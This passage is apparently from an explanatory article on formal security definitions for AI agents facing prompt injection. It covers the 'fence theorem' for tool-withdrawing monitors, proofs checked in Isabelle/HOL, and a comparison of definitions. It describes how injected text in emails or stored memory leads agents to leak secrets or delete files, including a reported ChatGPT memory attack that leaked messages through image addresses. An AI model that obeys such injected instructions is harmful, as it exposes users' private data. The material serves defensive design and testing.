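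Both examples assume that Alice's approval can be trusted. This is generous, since Claude Code's users often approve dangerous commands, but *Tool Approval* would leak even if Alice read every word.

### The fence theorem

*Fenced Summariser* is one case of a general result. If the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, does so no later than the agent's first read of untrusted content, and never gives those tools back, then the agent is relatively secure. This holds for every plan and for any text that the model might mistake for an instruction, under these conditions:

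- Each injection is a single tool call, not a longer program.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing depends on neither the secrets nor the monitor's responses.
- The run ends. For an agent that runs forever, the model must not be able to go on obeying injections without end.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The theorem also compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one read and the next.

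Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injection to follow. After it, the monitor silently denies every injected call. The attacker therefore sees exactly what the reference agent would have shown if it had paused during the real agent's denied calls.

What an injection can leak depends on where the fence is placed. In one set of examples, the agent reads an email and then a secret, and the plan sets the point at which the sending tool is withdrawn. If the tool is withdrawn after both reads, an injection in the email can send the secret before then. If it is withdrawn between the two reads, an injection can still send anything the agent remembered from before. Only a fence placed before the agent reads the email prevents both leaks.

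Dongol checked the theory and all the examples with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The development is about 31,600 lines in 89 files, and Dongol generated the theorems and proofs with the help of Anthropic's coding agent. The check establishes that the theorem follows from the definitions, but a team still has to examine its own software to determine whether a product matches those definitions.

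A real product is most likely to fall short on the assumptions behind this guarantee. Every tool call and every read must go through the monitor, the attacker must not see the monitor's refusals, and a new session must clear everything the model kept from untrusted content. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT that broke the last assumption. A document made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, which it loaded into later conversations. The instruction then made ChatGPT display images whose web addresses contained the user's messages. A fence that treats loading the memory as another untrusted read restores the guarantee.

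The fence also restricts the email assistant, which must read Lopez's email before it can answer her. If the monitor then withdraws `send_email`, the assistant can only draft replies. The team could have an employee approve each exact message, or it could keep automatic replies and limit `look_up_customer` and `search_inbox` to the sender's own data. Under the second option, an injection couldn't make the assistant send another customer's secrets, because the assistant couldn't read them. The fence theorem doesn't cover that option, though, so the team would need a separate argument for its security.

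### What relative security leaves out

Relative security covers only leaks. If a stranger's email makes an agent delete a file and the stranger sees nothing, the agent passes. Contextual security would catch the deletion if its oracles work. A company that cares about wrong refunds or lost records therefore needs a second test, even if it has a strong proof about leaks.

The theory also doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to run. That excludes the original email assistant, which chose each call after reading the results of the last. The version rebuilt around a program written in advance is much closer to what Dongol analyses. The theory also excludes systems of several agents and tools whose answer depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

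A monitor that denies every call is relatively secure, because neither agent then reveals anything. Dongol says a team has to check separately whether the assistant still completes its tasks. Removing a permission can also make a passing agent fail. Suppose a plan sends a secret to an outsider by design, and an injection puts the same secret into a web request. The agent passes, because the reference agent reveals the secret too. If the team removes the sending tool, the reference agent reveals nothing but the injected request still goes out, so the agent fails.

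The definition can also overlook how much an injection reveals. For example, an assistant might tell callers whether the PIN they guess is correct. Even with the reference agent, an attacker can tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them. The real agent therefore counts as secure even if an injection makes it send the whole PIN, which an honest caller would need thousands of guesses to find. Dongol offers a stricter version, uniform relative security, which fixes the reference agent's inputs without regard to the secret. The PIN assistant does not satisfy it, but any agent that meets the conditions of the fence theorem does.

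Finally, the theory contains no probabilities. It assumes the worst model that the stated conditions allow, so a defence that works 97% of the time counts as a failure. Spotlighting fails for every way of marking the text, since the worst model can ignore any marks. This result doesn't show how often a current model would ignore them, so a team still has to measure that by attacking the product.

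### The definitions compared, and what a team can use

| Definition | Accepts | Rejects | What a tester needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any instruction in data is an attack | The false dinner total | The recipe | Which text is data, and whether it contains an instruction |
| Contextual security | A file deletion that serves the user's task | The same deletion on a stranger's orders | The user's aim, the cause of each action, the origin of each input, and who may see what |
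| Noninterference | *Fenced Summariser* | *Meeting Reply*, and any other answer that depends on private data | What is secret, and what the attacker can see |
| Declassification | *Meeting Reply*, if the policy releases the calendar | *Reset Code* | What is secret, what the attacker can see, and what each task may release |
| Relative security | *Meeting Reply* | *Leaky Summariser* and *Reset Code* | What is secret, what the attacker can see, the fixed plan, and the monitor's rules |

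For a narrow product like the email assistant, declassification is probably the most practical of these, because the team can write its policy in one sentence: a reply may contain only the sender's own data. Relative security is more useful for a product that makes a new plan for each request, as long as an interpreter outside the model runs the plan. Contextual security covers the most kinds of harm, but a team can apply only parts of it exactly.

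Those parts are worth having. Ordinary code can check whether a user is logged in, and a team can write down the permission graph for a small product in an afternoon. For the email assistant, the graph would show that Lopez's record may go to support staff and to Lopez, and that text from a stranger may influence the wording of a reply but not its recipient. A model or a person still has to judge whether an action serves the user's aim, so the team shouldn't rely on that judgement alone to protect customer data.

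Comparing two runs is also a good test, and it doesn't require a proof. Dongol notes that each proven leak amounts to a concrete test case with two secrets and one hostile input. The team can put an invented address in Lopez's record, send the assistant a stranger's hostile email, and save every message and web request that leaves. It then changes the address and sends the same email again. If what leaves depends on the address, the stranger can learn something about it. The comparison can detect an address that the model has encoded or paraphrased, which a search for the exact text would miss. A model's wording varies by chance, so the team needs many runs with each address before it can attribute a difference to the address.

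Dongol draws several rules for monitors from the examples, some of which correct common habits. A limit of one email per request doesn't ensure that the right email goes out, because an injected instruction may send its own email first. A monitor that restores a withdrawn tool when the user makes a new request should also start a new session, or the old hostile email will still be in the context. The monitor should control what the agent reads as well as what it sends, since an agent that opens one of two pages on an attacker's site can reveal a secret by which one it chooses. Error messages need the same care, because an assistant that tells a stranger it can't send a message to Lopez's address, and includes the address, has leaked it.
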